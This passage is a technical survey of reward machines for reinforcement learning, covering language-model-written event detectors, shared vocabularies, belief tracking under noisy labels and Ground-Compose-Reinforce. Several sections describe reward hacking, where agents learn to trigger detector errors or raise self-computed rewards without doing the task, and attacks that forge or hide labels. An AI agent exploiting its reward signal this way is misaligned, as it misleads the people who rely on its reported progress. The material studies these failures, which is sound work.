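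The last two mismatches have little effect on the reward. `opened_red_door` returns true once the agent steps into the doorway, so the reward is only slightly late. `lost_y_key` checks only that the agent isn't holding the yellow key, but the machine uses it only in u1, after the agent has picked that key up. A failed unit test shows that a function's code doesn't match its name, but someone still has to check the machine to see whether the mismatch affects the reward.

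A model's detectors can look more reliable in familiar environments than they would be elsewhere, because the model may have seen code for those environments during training. *GRACE* (2025), which uses a language model to infer rewards from expert behavior, adds three new BabyAI levels, partly to address this concern. In one, the agent must place an object on an empty cell strictly between two others, in the same row or column. Good test states for a detector would include one where the object is in line with the other two but beyond one end, and one where it is diagonally adjacent to both. Another level requires a red ball in the right-hand room and a blue ball in the left-hand room. A test on the x-coordinate would be appropriate for that level, because left and right are part of the task.

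*Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) tests model-written detectors on recorded episodes instead of with unit tests, which someone has to think of in advance. Its system shows GPT-4 one image of the starting state and one of the completed task. GPT-4 then proposes sub-tasks and writes Python scripts that check camera images to see whether each sub-task is complete. The system runs each script on 2 episodes by an expert agent and 100 episodes of random actions. A script passes if it reports completion in both expert episodes and in fewer than 10% of the random ones. If it fails, GPT-4 revises it.

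The random episodes revealed a mistake in a MiniGrid task. GPT-4's first script for getting the key checked whether the agent was close to it, and the agent came close enough in 43% of the random episodes. The revised script checks whether the key has disappeared from the image. GPT-4 needed several attempts for most scripts. The check for an open door failed four times before it passed, and in a robot task, a script for recognizing an M-shaped block failed 11 times. With the final scripts as extra rewards, an agent learned an 8 by 8 DoorKey task that the same algorithm didn't learn from the environment's reward alone. But Venuto and colleagues had made every key and door yellow, so their scripts also depended on particular colors.

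This procedure would catch some faults in ARM-FM's detectors, but only if the test episodes included enough different maps. On a map without a red door, `opened_red_door` would never return true in an expert episode, so it would fail. On the tutorial map, `entered_goal_room` would return true as soon as the agent was on the left-hand side, so it would fail the random test. If all the episodes used the map the model wrote the code for, both functions could pass.

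The 10% limit is also lenient. A detector that wrongly reports completion in 5% of random episodes has about a 97% chance of passing by making that error in fewer than 10 of the 100 test episodes. During training, an agent could learn to cause the error deliberately, making it much more frequent than in the test. Random actions also seldom take an agent through two locked doors, so they provide little evidence about detectors for later stages of a task.

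Venuto and colleagues describe another fault that their procedure can miss. Suppose the task is to put several red blocks into a bowl, but the script checks for only one of them. The expert eventually puts that block in the bowl, and a random agent rarely does, so the script passes. It would reward an agent for moving a single block. They suggest also requiring the script to report success only near the end of an expert episode. The script in this example would fail that requirement because it would report success too early.

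Expert episodes give little information about setbacks, because an expert has no reason to drop the key and go back for it. Testing events such as `lost_y_key` requires episodes in which someone drops the key on purpose. The test would also have to look for the change from holding the key to not holding it, since the agent starts every episode without the key.

The positive loop in Meta-World could pass all these tests, because each detector may be perfectly accurate. Finding the loop requires a separate check of the machine. A program can do this without the environment by adding up the rewards around every loop, which takes almost no time with five states and nine rewarded transitions. The same program could list every state with more than one outgoing event, so that a person can decide which event takes priority when two are true at once.

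## One vocabulary for a whole set of tasks: RM-VLM

ARM-FM creates new events for every task. In RM-VLM, Parac, Ardon and colleagues instead give a language model all the tasks planned for an environment, and it writes one list of propositions for the whole set. A vision-language model then detects these events in recorded images. Labeling one environment's recordings took between 30 and 125 hours of GPU time, so the main benefit of a shared list is that researchers can do this once and reuse the labels for every task.

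The tests cover three environments with four tasks each. GeoGrid, which Li and colleagues created, is an 8 by 8 grid with a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. In OGBench-Scene, a robot arm works with a cube, a drawer and a window, and two buttons lock the drawer and the window. In MiniWorld-Pickup, an agent collects boxes and balls in the same three colors in a 3D room. The open model Gemma-4-31B wrote the vocabularies and the machines.

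### What the prompt allows in a vocabulary

The prompt contains a description of the scene, the list of tasks and a few rules about which propositions to include. Each proposition must describe something a task refers to directly, either an action the agent completes or a state it should reach or avoid. This rule prevents the surplus detail of Vocabulary 3 in the cup example. In OGBench-Scene, it excludes the gripper's position, which no task mentions and which would need its own detectors.

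The prompt also forbids propositions for preconditions and intermediate steps, such as the gripper touching the drawer's handle. A machine that rewarded the touch would favor one way of opening the drawer, even though any way is acceptable. Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off in choosing how detailed propositions should be in *PlatoLTL*, a method for training agents to follow temporal logic formulas. If the only proposition is "done", the automaton has no subgoals and the agent gets no reward until the end. Finer propositions provide milestones but also prescribe one way of doing the task.

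Some preconditions are still useful. The robot has to unlock the drawer before opening it, and the prompt for writing machines calls for a separate transition for such a step even if the task doesn't mention it. The task "Open both the drawer and the window" doesn't mention locks, so on its own it would give the model no proposition for that transition, and the two prompts would conflict. But another task on the list is to close both and lock them again, so the shared vocabulary includes the locks, and the machine for opening can use them.

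A further rule is that the vocabulary should distinguish exactly the objects and attributes that the tasks distinguish, so that the model can write every subgoal and constraint as a formula over the propositions. This rule would have excluded Vocabulary 1, because "bring a clean cup" distinguishes clean cups from dirty ones. But the rule depends on the wording of the tasks, so it wouldn't have helped with the cup slipping from the gripper, a possibility the instruction doesn't mention.

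The prompt forbids propositions that involve counting, such as "the agent has visited both red objects". GeoGrid looks the same before and after a visit, so a detector given one image could not determine whether this is true. Without them, the detector reports only where the agent is now, and the machine state records where it has been.

Finally, no two propositions may be negations of each other. If a vocabulary contained both "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is not open", two detectors would check the same fact and could contradict each other, as ARM-FM's separate functions for *has_key* and *not_has_key* could. RM-VLM's guards can use "not", so one proposition is enough. If an open drawer closes again, "not open" becomes true, and the machine can react to the setback without a new event.

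However, opposites in ordinary English are not always negations. The expert's vocabulary for OGBench-Scene has a proposition for "the window is fully open" but none for "the window is closed". In the task of closing and locking everything, a guard can therefore express a closed window only as "not fully open", which is also true when the window is halfway along its track. A vocabulary with both "fully open" and "fully closed" would fix this without breaking the rule.

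### Six objects, or three colors and two shapes

For GeoGrid, the expert chose five propositions: *red*, *green*, *blue*, *circle* and *triangle*. Each is true when the agent stands on an object with that property. The model instead produced six propositions, one for each object, which can be called *red_triangle*, *red_circle* and so on. Each vocabulary can express the other:

- *red_triangle* is "*red* and *triangle*", and the other five objects work the same way.
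- *red* is "*red_triangle* or *red_circle*".
- *triangle* is "*red_triangle* or *green_triangle* or *blue_triangle*".

Only seven labels can occur in each vocabulary, and they match one to one. For example, the expert's label {red, triangle} matches the model's {red_triangle}. Replacing each proposition in a machine's guards with the matching formula therefore converts the machine from one vocabulary to the other. If the labels are correct, the converted machine passes through the same states and gives the same rewards as the original in every episode.

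The table shows the guards for the four GeoGrid tasks. Its last column shows what happens if the vocabulary has only the three colors.

| Task | Expert's propositions | Model's propositions | With colors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence: red triangle, then green triangle, then blue triangle | *red* and *triangle*, then *green* and *triangle*, then *blue* and *triangle* | *red_triangle*, then *green_triangle*, then *blue_triangle* | three circles earn the same reward |
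| Loop: repeat that sequence | the same guards, then back to the start | the same guards, then back to the start | three circles earn the same reward |
| Logic: all six objects, both red ones first, then both blue, then both green | a separate guard for each color with each shape | one proposition for each object | two visits to one red object count as visits to both |
| Safety: a red, then a blue, then a green object, never a triangle | *red* and *circle*, and so on; *triangle* ends the episode | *red_circle*, and so on; any of the three triangles ends the episode | the machine can't register a triangle |

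All four tasks need shape propositions, because without them each task has a pair of histories that should get different rewards but produce the same label trace. A task such as "go to a red object, then a blue one" needs only colors, and if every task on the list were like that, the prompt's rules would require leaving the shapes out. Adding "avoid triangles" later would then require a new proposition and new labels for the recordings. *PlatoLTL* has a similar limitation, because it can handle new instances of a known predicate but not a predicate that was missing from training.

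None of the four task descriptions contains the word "circle". The expert could have left *circle* out, since an object that isn't a triangle must be a circle, and the other four propositions would still distinguish all seven cases. But the redundant proposition helps to reveal errors. The label {red} would mean a red circle if *circle* were left out, but with *circle* in the vocabulary it is impossible, because every object has a shape. RM-VLM uses such impossible labels to discount false reports.

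The model's six propositions don't allow this check either. Suppose the agent is on an empty cell and each detector independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false report. One false report is enough to satisfy the guard *red_triangle*, while the expert's guard, "*red* and *triangle*", requires two at once, which has a one-in-a-million chance. But if each detector misses a true proposition equally often, the expert's guard is about twice as likely to miss a real visit, because both of its detectors must be right.

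The expert's vocabulary also grows more slowly. Ten colors and ten shapes would need 20 propositions, compared with 100 if each object had its own, and "avoid triangles" would still use one proposition instead of ten.

### How the researchers compared vocabularies and machines

Because the model could name and divide propositions differently from the expert, Parac, Ardon and colleagues couldn't compare the two lists word for word. They used the same language model, with its randomness turned off, to rewrite each generated proposition as a formula over the expert's propositions, like the translations above. In every run, the generated vocabulary could express all the expert propositions that the tasks required.

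The model wrote 173 propositions in total, and 172 of them appeared in at least one of the machines it then built. This suggests that the vocabularies contained few unnecessary propositions, but the model may have used some just because they were on the list.

One weakness of the translation step is that the same model wrote and interpreted the propositions. Translation can also lose distinctions that the expert's vocabulary lacks. If the model had proposed "the window is fully closed", the nearest available formula would have been "not fully open", and the comparison would have treated the two as the same.

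Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared machines by the label sequences that lead to the accepting state, the terminal state for a completed task. Two machines count as equivalent if they have the same minimal accepting sequences of up to 15 labels. The Sequence task has one such sequence, with three labels. Logic has eight, each with six labels, because the agent can visit the two objects of each color in either order. Loop never ends, so they compared the sequences that complete one cycle. For the generated vocabularies, they first translated the expert's sequences into the model's propositions.

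The strictness of this test depends on what "minimal" means. If it means that no label can be removed, a Safety machine that ignores triangles has the same minimal sequence as one that ends the episode on a triangle: red circle, blue circle, green circle. The test would then treat them as equivalent, although the first lets the agent walk over triangles. If "minimal" means only that the machine doesn't accept before the sequence ends, the test would also include sequences with a detour over a triangle and would distinguish the two machines.

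| Who chose the propositions | How the model built the machine | Runs that matched the expert's machine |
|---|---|---|
| expert | one machine for each independent subgoal | 120 of 120 |
| language model | one machine for each independent subgoal | 114 of 120 |
| expert | a single machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |

Of the six failures with generated propositions, two were on the task of opening the drawer and window, three on MiniWorld's version of Logic, and one on MiniWorld's task of picking up a ball, a box and another ball. All six machines were malformed, for example because two guards out of the same state could be true at once. A program can find overlapping guards by trying every possible label, and then request a new machine.

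The last row of the table shows that dividing the task into subgoals made more difference than the source of the vocabulary. With a single machine for the whole task, the model failed in all 30 runs on three OGBench-Scene tasks that have several valid orders. One of these tasks is to open the drawer and the window. If the model instead writes one machine for the drawer and one for the window, a program can join them by parallel composition, which Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020) define in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each state of the joint machine is a pair of states, one from each smaller machine. If the drawer and the window can each be locked, unlocked or open, the two three-state machines produce nine pairs. The program covers every order automatically, whereas a model that writes the joint machine directly has to get all nine states and their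 transitions right.

### Which red object?

Even with a suitable vocabulary, a guard can be too loose. In GeoGrid's Logic task, the agent must visit both red objects before any blue one. Suppose the machine moves from "no red object visited" to "one visited" when *red* is true, and from there to "both visited" when *red* is true again after the agent has left the cell. The agent could then reach "both visited" by stepping onto the red triangle, off it and back on. If the machine treated blue and green the same way, the agent could finish the task by visiting three triangles twice each, without reaching a circle.

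The machine needs one state for "triangle visited" and another for "circle visited" to record which red object the agent has visited, with the guards "*red* and *triangle*" and "*red* and *circle*". Each color then takes four transitions, two for the first object and two for the second, for a total of 12. Another six end the episode without a reward if the agent visits a color too early. The total of 18 matches the machine that Li and colleagues wrote by hand, which has 10 states.

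When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five expert propositions, it got the Logic machine wrong by a single transition in all five trials. OpenAI's o3 got it right every time.

*FORM* avoids the extra states by using first-order logic to write guards about whole groups of objects. A guard such as "all red objects" becomes true once every red object has appeared in a label since the machine entered its current state. Three such guards would replace the 12 transitions in Logic. The machine then needs labels that identify individual objects and a record of the labels it has read in its current state.

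Parac, Ardon and colleagues instead kept ordinary guards and added hand-written notes, which they call physical constraints, to the machine prompt. For GeoGrid, they wrote that the agent can be on only one object at a time and that every object has one color and one shape. They also listed the six possible combinations and pointed out that a guard with only a color matches two different objects. Gemma-4-31B then wrote a correct Logic machine in all ten runs with either vocabulary. Since both the model and the prompt differed from those in Li and colleagues' test, the result doesn't show how much the notes helped.

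In MiniWorld-Pickup, two guards on *red* alone would work. An object disappears when the agent picks it up, so the second red pickup must involve the other red object. The correct guard depends on a fact about the environment that the task description doesn't mention, and a person supplied that fact in the notes.

The notes for OGBench-Scene state that an open drawer can close again and that the robot can re-engage a released lock. The machine prompt then requires a transition back to an earlier state for each condition that can be undone. This addresses the kind of omission that people had to correct in ARM-FM, where the model did not account for the agent dropping the key. But it works only if the person writing the notes has thought of the setback.

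Some notes are closer to design advice than to physics. The MiniWorld-Pickup notes tell the model to add a rejecting transition for every out-of-order pickup when a task has a strict sequence. Both these notes and the GeoGrid notes use the expert's own symbols, such as `r&c` for a red circle. With a generated vocabulary, the model had to work out which of its propositions these symbols referred to. It evidently managed this in GeoGrid, where all 40 machines matched, but the setup still relied on an expert's idea of how to divide the events. The match rates therefore describe a language model working with an expert's notes, and a user with a new environment would have to write similar notes.

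Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained all their policies with the expert's propositions and machines. They did not test generated vocabularies in training, so the agents' success rates are not evidence that those vocabularies work there. Even in GeoGrid, where the generated and expert vocabularies are equivalent in principle, the vision-language model would have to answer different questions about each image. It might be better or worse at recognizing a red triangle than at recognizing red and triangles separately, and its mistakes would affect the machine through different guards.

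## When the true event cannot be seen

A guard can specify the right event and still fail if there is no reliable way to detect whether the event happened. Li and colleagues studied this problem in a 2024 paper on noisy environments, using a mining robot as the main example. The robot moves around a small grid, observes its position and can dig. It earns a reward of 1 for digging up at least one piece of gold and bringing it to a depot in the bottom-left corner, and loses 0.02 for each move.

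Four cells on the right side of the grid contain gold. Two cells in the second column contain iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that the robot can't reliably tell from gold. For each of these six cells, the robot has a fixed estimate of the probability that it contains gold. The estimates for the two pyrite cells are 0.6 and 0.3, so one of them looks like a good place to dig.

The reward machine has two propositions, *gold* (the robot has just dug up gold) and *depot* (the robot is at the depot). When *gold* is true in u0, the machine moves to u1. When *depot* is true in u1, it gives the reward and ends the task. The robot always detects *depot* correctly, so it is unsure only whether the machine is in u0 or u1.

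Li and colleagues call the source of the robot's estimates an abstraction model. It takes the history of observations and actions and returns a high-level feature, which may be wrong. An ordinary detector is one kind, but others return probabilities or estimate the machine state directly.

In this framework, the environment computes rewards from the true labels, and the agent receives those rewards during training. The agent never needs the true labels to act, and after training it doesn't need the rewards either.

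### The machine state as a hidden variable

Li and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations may not reveal the full state. The full state here is a pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the machine state. After action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability, and the machine moves to u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), where L is the true labeling function. The agent's observations depend only on the environment state, so the agent has to infer u from its history.

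The abstraction model doesn't appear in this construction. The agent could compute the model's output from its own history, so the output adds no information. Since the reward also comes from the true labels, replacing one abstraction model with another doesn't change which behavior is best. A good model only makes that behavior easier to learn. In ARM-FM, by contrast, changing a detector changes the reward.

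Another theorem shows that an agent that observes the full environment state gains nothing from also seeing the true labels, because the labels depend only on states and actions it has already observed. In the gold mine, for example, the gold never moves and the robot sees where it digs, so with enough true rewards at the depot, it can learn which cells are worth digging in.

If the environment is partially observable, seeing the labels can change the best behavior. In the paper's example, the environment is in one of two equally likely hidden states. The state never changes, and the agent's observation is the same in both. One action earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and another action earns it in the second. An agent that can only guess earns 5 over ten steps on average. If a label reveals the state after the first action, the agent can average 9.5.

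The cup robot's camera can't show dirt, but if the clean cup is always in cell 5, the robot would learn from true rewards to fetch that one. If someone swapped the cups at random before each episode, the robot would need the label.

### Three ways to track the machine state

Learning from the agent's full history without the reward machine is possible in principle but slow. Li and colleagues instead split the work into two parts. One part estimates the machine's state, and the other chooses actions based on that estimate and the observations. They compare three methods for estimating the state.

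**Trusting each label.** The abstraction model returns a single label, and the machine treats it as true. In the gold mine, the robot counts a dig as gold if its estimate for the cell is at least 0.5. This is correct for five of the six cells. The sixth is a pyrite cell with an estimate of 0.6, so digging there moves the machine to u1 by mistake. The machine then stays in u1, because an error at one step carries over to every later step.

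**Updating a belief as if errors were independent.** The abstraction model returns a probability for each possible label, and the method keeps a machine-state belief. The new probability of machine state u is

b′(u) = Σ b(v) × P(label), summed over every machine state v and label for which δ(v, label) = u.

In the gold mine, this means that one dig changes b to b + (1 − b)p, where b is the probability that the robot already has gold and p is its estimate for the cell. If b starts at zero, k digs in the same cell raise it to 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows the result for the cell where p is 0.3.

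| Digs in the same cell | Belief with independent updates | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83 | 0.30 |

The cell either has gold or doesn't, so if the first dig finds none, neither will the next four. The errors are perfectly correlated, but the formula treats the digs as independent. This cell contains pyrite, so the robot becomes 83% confident of an event that never happened.

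The same formula can be correct for digs in different cells. If the contents of the two pyrite cells were independent, the correct belief after digging once in each would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. The robot therefore has to know which digs count as new evidence, and a list of label probabilities doesn't include that information.

Independent updates also can't use later evidence to correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the robot digs once in the 0.3 cell and then gets a reading that proves the cell holds pyrite. The belief that the machine is in u1 should drop to zero. But the machine has no transition from u1 back to u0, so the method can't lower that belief below 0.3, whatever the abstraction model returns. Li and colleagues prove the general result with a similar example.

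The abstraction model can also predict the machine state directly, by taking the whole history and returning a probability for each state. In the gold mine, the model only needs to update these probabilities on the first dig in each cell. In larger environments, Li and colleagues train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, on histories paired with the true machine states. The network can learn that some errors repeat.

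With a perfect abstraction model, all three methods give the correct belief when the agent sees the full environment state, but only direct prediction is guaranteed to do so in partially observable environments. However, its network learns the states of one particular machine, so a new task over the same vocabulary needs a new network, whereas the other two methods can reuse their detectors. The network may also be inaccurate for transitions that are rare in its training data.

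### What the agents learned to do

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the gold mine and three larger environments:

- In Traffic Light, an agent with a forward-facing camera drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home. If it runs a red light, it gets a penalty when it arrives home.
- In Kitchen, an agent must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-third chance of being done already, but the agent can't check from outside the kitchen.
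- In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of one of 18 colors, touches the pillar of that color and then enters a portal.

For each larger environment, the abstraction models trained on 2,000 episodes of random actions, labeled with the true propositions and machine states. The episodes totaled between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps per environment. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the models also continued training on new data while the agent was learning.

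| Environment | Trusting each label | Independent updates | Predicting the machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | digs in the 0.6 pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | goes in and does the chores | stays outside the kitchen | goes in and does the chores |
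| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

Over eight runs per environment, agents that predicted the reward machine's state learned about as fast as agents with access to the true labels, and they finished with similar rewards. A recurrent agent that did not use the reward machine made little progress in any of the larger environments.

The agent in Traffic Light can't see the light when it drives backward. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "no violation", and the method that treats each label as certain never registers a possible violation. Independent updates work well there because the belief still includes the chance that the light was red.

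In Kitchen, the results are reversed. With independent updates, the agent's belief that a given chore is done rises to 1 − (2/3)^t after t steps outside the kitchen. After ten steps it is about 98%, and the belief that all three are done is about 95%, while the true probability that all three are done is 1 in 27, or about 4%. The agent therefore has no incentive to go in. The method that trusts each label assumes, wrongly, that no chore is ever done in advance, but this sends the agent into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing.

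In Colour Matching, all three methods produced good policies, although only direct prediction tracked the machine state accurately on random episodes. The other two detectors were least reliable when the car was barely close enough to a pillar to count as touching it. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to drive closer, which removed the uncertainty. The true reward gave the agents a reason to avoid situations where their detectors were unreliable.

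Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as an abstraction model in Traffic Light, without any training on the environment. They rendered each step as an image and asked for the color of the cell that contained the agent. On 100 test episodes, they measured how much probability each tracking method gave to the true machine state. Both methods that work from labels did nearly as well with GPT-4o as with a network trained on true labels, and much better than with an untrained network. They didn't train an agent on GPT-4o's labels in this experiment. A newer model might identify the colors more accurately, but it still couldn't identify the color of a light that is not in the image.

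### When the detector also sets the reward

The agents in the gold mine, Traffic Light and Kitchen learned bad habits even though every training reward was correct. So a correct reward doesn't guarantee a good policy when the agent tracks its progress badly. But it does make the failure visible. A robot that brings pyrite to the depot earns nothing, and a researcher who sees the low score can try a better tracking method.

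If the agent computes its reward from its own detectors, that check disappears. Suppose the mining robot had no true reward and instead gave itself a reward at the depot equal to its current belief that it has gold. With independent updates and a discount factor of 0.99, digging k times in the 0.3 cell multiplies this reward by (1 − 0.7^k) × 0.99^k. If the robot digs only in that cell, ten digs maximize this factor, at about 0.88. The robot would learn to dig ten times in worthless rock, and its measured reward would rise.

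Correlation between errors matters even more in this setting. In the cup task, waiting at the desk for a false label was worth only about 0.02, compared with 0.60 for a real delivery, but the 0.02 figure assumed independent errors. A trained classifier usually makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input. If glare at the desk always makes the detectors report that the robot is holding a clean cup, then under Vocabulary 2 the robot can walk to the desk, wait one step and collect a reward worth 0.95^2, or about 0.90. The agent can learn to return to such inputs every time, even if they make up a tiny share of the test data.

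### Ground-Compose-Reinforce

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues train agents in exactly this way, with no reward from the environment. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the true propositions from the environment state, using recorded episodes in which every state has a label.
2. Write a reward machine over those propositions.
3. Let the agent practice, with the network as the labeling function and the machine's output as the reward.

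Any error in the network is therefore an error in the reward. In return, the same network works for every machine over the vocabulary.

A robot that acts at random almost never picks up a box, so these rewards alone would be too rare to learn from. The method therefore also uses the recorded episodes to learn two estimates for each proposition: how close a state is to making it true, and how close to making it false. To measure progress toward a guard, the method takes the smallest estimate among propositions joined by "and" and the largest among alternatives joined by "or", then uses the result as a potential for reward shaping.

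These combined estimates can be far off. Suppose the guard is "*red* and *triangle*", and the agent is one step from a red circle, two steps from a green triangle and ten steps from the red triangle. With a discount factor of 0.97, the estimates for *red* and *triangle* are 0.97 and 0.94, so the combined estimate is 0.94. The correct value is 0.97^10, or about 0.74.

Potential-based shaping normally leaves the best policies unchanged even when the potential is inaccurate. Li and colleagues gave up part of this guarantee by omitting the discount factor from the shaping formula, because the simpler version worked much better in their experiments.

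They tested the method in GeoGrid, the grid of colored shapes that RM-VLM later used, and in DrawerWorld, where a robot arm handles three boxes and two drawers. For GeoGrid, they recorded 5,000 episodes of 100 random actions each. For DrawerWorld, they operated the arm by hand for 350 episodes, which included failed grips and dropped boxes. They never deliberately handled more than one box in an episode. Training a detector network took at most 30 minutes on one GPU.

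The table gives the average true reward over five runs. The last column is for a comparison network that learned to predict the reward for each whole task from the same episodes, without propositions or a reward machine.

| Task | Best recorded episode | Full method | Without shaping | Whole-task reward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence (GeoGrid) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Loop (GeoGrid) | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
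| Logic (GeoGrid) | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Safety (GeoGrid) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Hold the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the red, blue and green boxes in order | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncover the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The agent learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recorded episode showed this. The detectors had examples of each box being lifted, and the reward machine specified the order. The examples had to cover enough different states but didn't have to show the complete task.

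Li and colleagues looked for reward hacking by comparing the reward each agent computed for itself with the reward under the true labels. They found it with the whole-task network, whose agents in DrawerWorld earned high predicted rewards but almost no true reward. With Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the computed rewards in GeoGrid were close to perfect, and on every task the true reward improved as the agent increased its computed reward. The paper reports no policies that exploited the detectors for single propositions.

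A likely reason is that the whole-task network had no successful example of picking up all three boxes, so it had to extrapolate what success would look like. An agent has many chances to find a state where the resulting estimate is too high. To earn a false reward from the reward machine, the agent would have to trigger errors in several detectors in the right order, and each detector had both positive and negative examples.

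Detection was also fairly easy in these tests. DrawerWorld gives the network object positions as numbers, so deciding whether a box is off the ground requires no image recognition. GeoGrid's images encode each cell's color and shape in separate layers. A handwritten labeling function produced the training labels, so the experiments also avoided errors by human annotators. Li and colleagues warn that unclear or badly learned propositions could lead to harmful behavior, however precise the machine is.

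### Learning the machine from unreliable labels

Unreliable labels cause a different problem when the automaton is unknown. A program that learns automata from label traces normally looks for one that fits every trace, so a single false label can rule out the correct machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM to deal with this.

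Prob-IRM stores a probability for each proposition at each step instead of a definite label, then samples ordinary label traces from these probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a five-step trace has three entries where a proposition is detected, each with probability 0.9, and seven where it is absent, each with probability 0.99. A sample matches the most likely label in every entry with probability 0.9^3 × 0.99^7, or about 68%, so roughly a third of samples differ in at least one entry.

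The learning program, ILASP, scores each candidate machine by its length plus a penalty for every sampled trace it gets wrong, and picks the machine with the lowest score. ILASP can leave a strange trace unexplained if explaining it would make the machine much longer. The agent starts training with the current machine, and Prob-IRM learns a new one when the machine's predictions no longer fit how episodes end.

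Prob-IRM requires knowing for certain whether each episode ended in success, in failure or without a result. A false label can therefore mislead the learner but can't make a failed episode count as a success. In this respect, Prob-IRM is like the gold mine example and unlike Ground-Compose-Reinforce.

Parać and colleagues tested three OfficeWorld tasks and made the sensor for the first event unreliable (in CoffeeMail, the sensors for both coffee and mail). A detection was correct with a probability of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5, depending on the setting. In most settings, the agents did as well as those with handcrafted machines, after a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were CoffeeMail at 0.5 and VisitABCD at 0.8 and 0.5. When all three relevant sensors were unreliable in the coffee task, runs at 0.5 didn't finish within 24 hours, and the practical limit was about 0.75.

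They also tried trusting every label whose probability exceeded a threshold. When detections had a probability of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well and a threshold of 0.9 made learning impossible. Every positive reading from a sensor has the same probability in this setup, so a threshold accepts either all of them or none. A designer who doesn't know the noise level could easily set the threshold on the wrong side of that probability.

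Prob-IRM uses the independent belief update, the method that failed in the gold mine and the kitchen. Its sensor model treats errors at different steps as unrelated, so its experiments don't include correlated errors. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* instead treats each state's label as fixed, which avoids counting the same evidence twice. But as Parać and colleagues point out, this fails if the layout changes between episodes.

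The 2026 successor by Parac and colleagues replaces the original tables of action values with neural network policies, so it can use beliefs directly instead of rounding each one to a few decimals for table lookup. It also works in continuous environments and collects traces in parallel. Its agents again performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines, and better than recurrent agents without a machine.

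### Labels changed on purpose

Sensor noise is random, but an attacker can choose which label to change and when. Lorenzo Nodari addressed such attacks in a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Brescia, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-Based Reinforcement Learning*. According to Li and colleagues, Nodari and Federico Cerutti also showed in experiments that existing reward machine algorithms are brittle when labels are noisy. Parać and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether learning from noisy traces also protects against deliberate attacks.

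The gold mine example shows why resistance to random noise may not be enough. If a robot trusts each label and its sensor randomly misses one real event in a thousand, it will almost always register the gold it digs up. But an attacker who can hide one label would hide the *gold* label, and the reward machine would stay in u0 while the robot carries the gold. Adding one false *gold* label at the start would send the robot to the depot with nothing.

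If the proposition were a lasting one, such as "the robot is carrying gold", a machine that can move back to u0 would recover at the next correct label, as with *clean* in the cup task. The attacker would then have to keep altering the labels.

Keeping a belief over machine states doesn't solve the problem if each update treats its reading as independent evidence. Suppose each positive reading has a 0.8 probability of being correct. One forged reading raises the belief that the robot has gold from 0 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.96.

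The effect of an attack also depends on when it happens. An attack after training misleads a policy that may otherwise be sound, but if it happens during training, while the agent is computing its own rewards, the agent learns the wrong task. In the first version of Ground-Compose-Reinforce, Li and colleagues warn that attackers could design inputs that make an agent register subgoals it hasn't reached. An agent trained on such inputs would keep the behavior it learned even after the attack stopped.

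## Asking a vision-language model which events occurred

Ground-Compose-Reinforce needs a true label for every recorded state before it can train its detectors. RM-VLM instead gets its labels from Gemma-4-31B, the open vision-language model that also wrote its vocabularies and machines. Gemma labels recorded episodes without extra training, and a small neural network then learns to reproduce those labels. The small network does the labeling while the agent acts, because querying Gemma at every step would take too much compute.

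### One question about one proposition

Each of Parac and Ardon's queries for GeoGrid and the robot-arm environment, OGBench-Scene, covers one episode and one proposition. It contains:

- a description of the scene
- a yes-or-no question that defines the proposition
- one reference frame in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false
- the frames of the episode, in order

Gemma has to describe the visual evidence briefly and then give a 1 or a 0 for each frame. It labels every frame in GeoGrid but only every tenth frame in OGBench-Scene, which has a million recorded steps, and the researchers interpolate the labels in between. The robot arm is transparent in the images, so it hides less of the scene than a real arm would.

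In ARM-FM, the name of a Python function had to serve as the event's definition. Here one or two sentences define the event, and their wording determines what the agent is rewarded for. The question about the window specifies that "a partially open window does not count" and that the handle must be all the way down, near the buttons. Without these details, Gemma could count a window halfway along its track, and the reward machine would reward an unfinished task.

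The scene description also gives rules for inferring facts from the image. A red handle means that the drawer or window is locked, and a cube that isn't visible is inside the drawer. The rule about the cube lets Gemma label something it can't see, but it works only because the cube can't be hidden anywhere else. If the cube fell behind the drawer, the rule would produce a false label and possibly a false reward.

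### Pickups as disappearances

The propositions in MiniWorld-Pickup are momentary, so a single image can't show whether they are true. Parac and Ardon instead show Gemma the whole episode and ask, for each of the six objects, for the frame in which it disappears, or −1 if it never does.

An object also leaves the picture when the agent turns away. Gemma is therefore told in the question to count a disappearance only if the object vanishes while the camera stays still. The exception is when the agent walks right up to an object and the object never appears again, which counts as a pickup.

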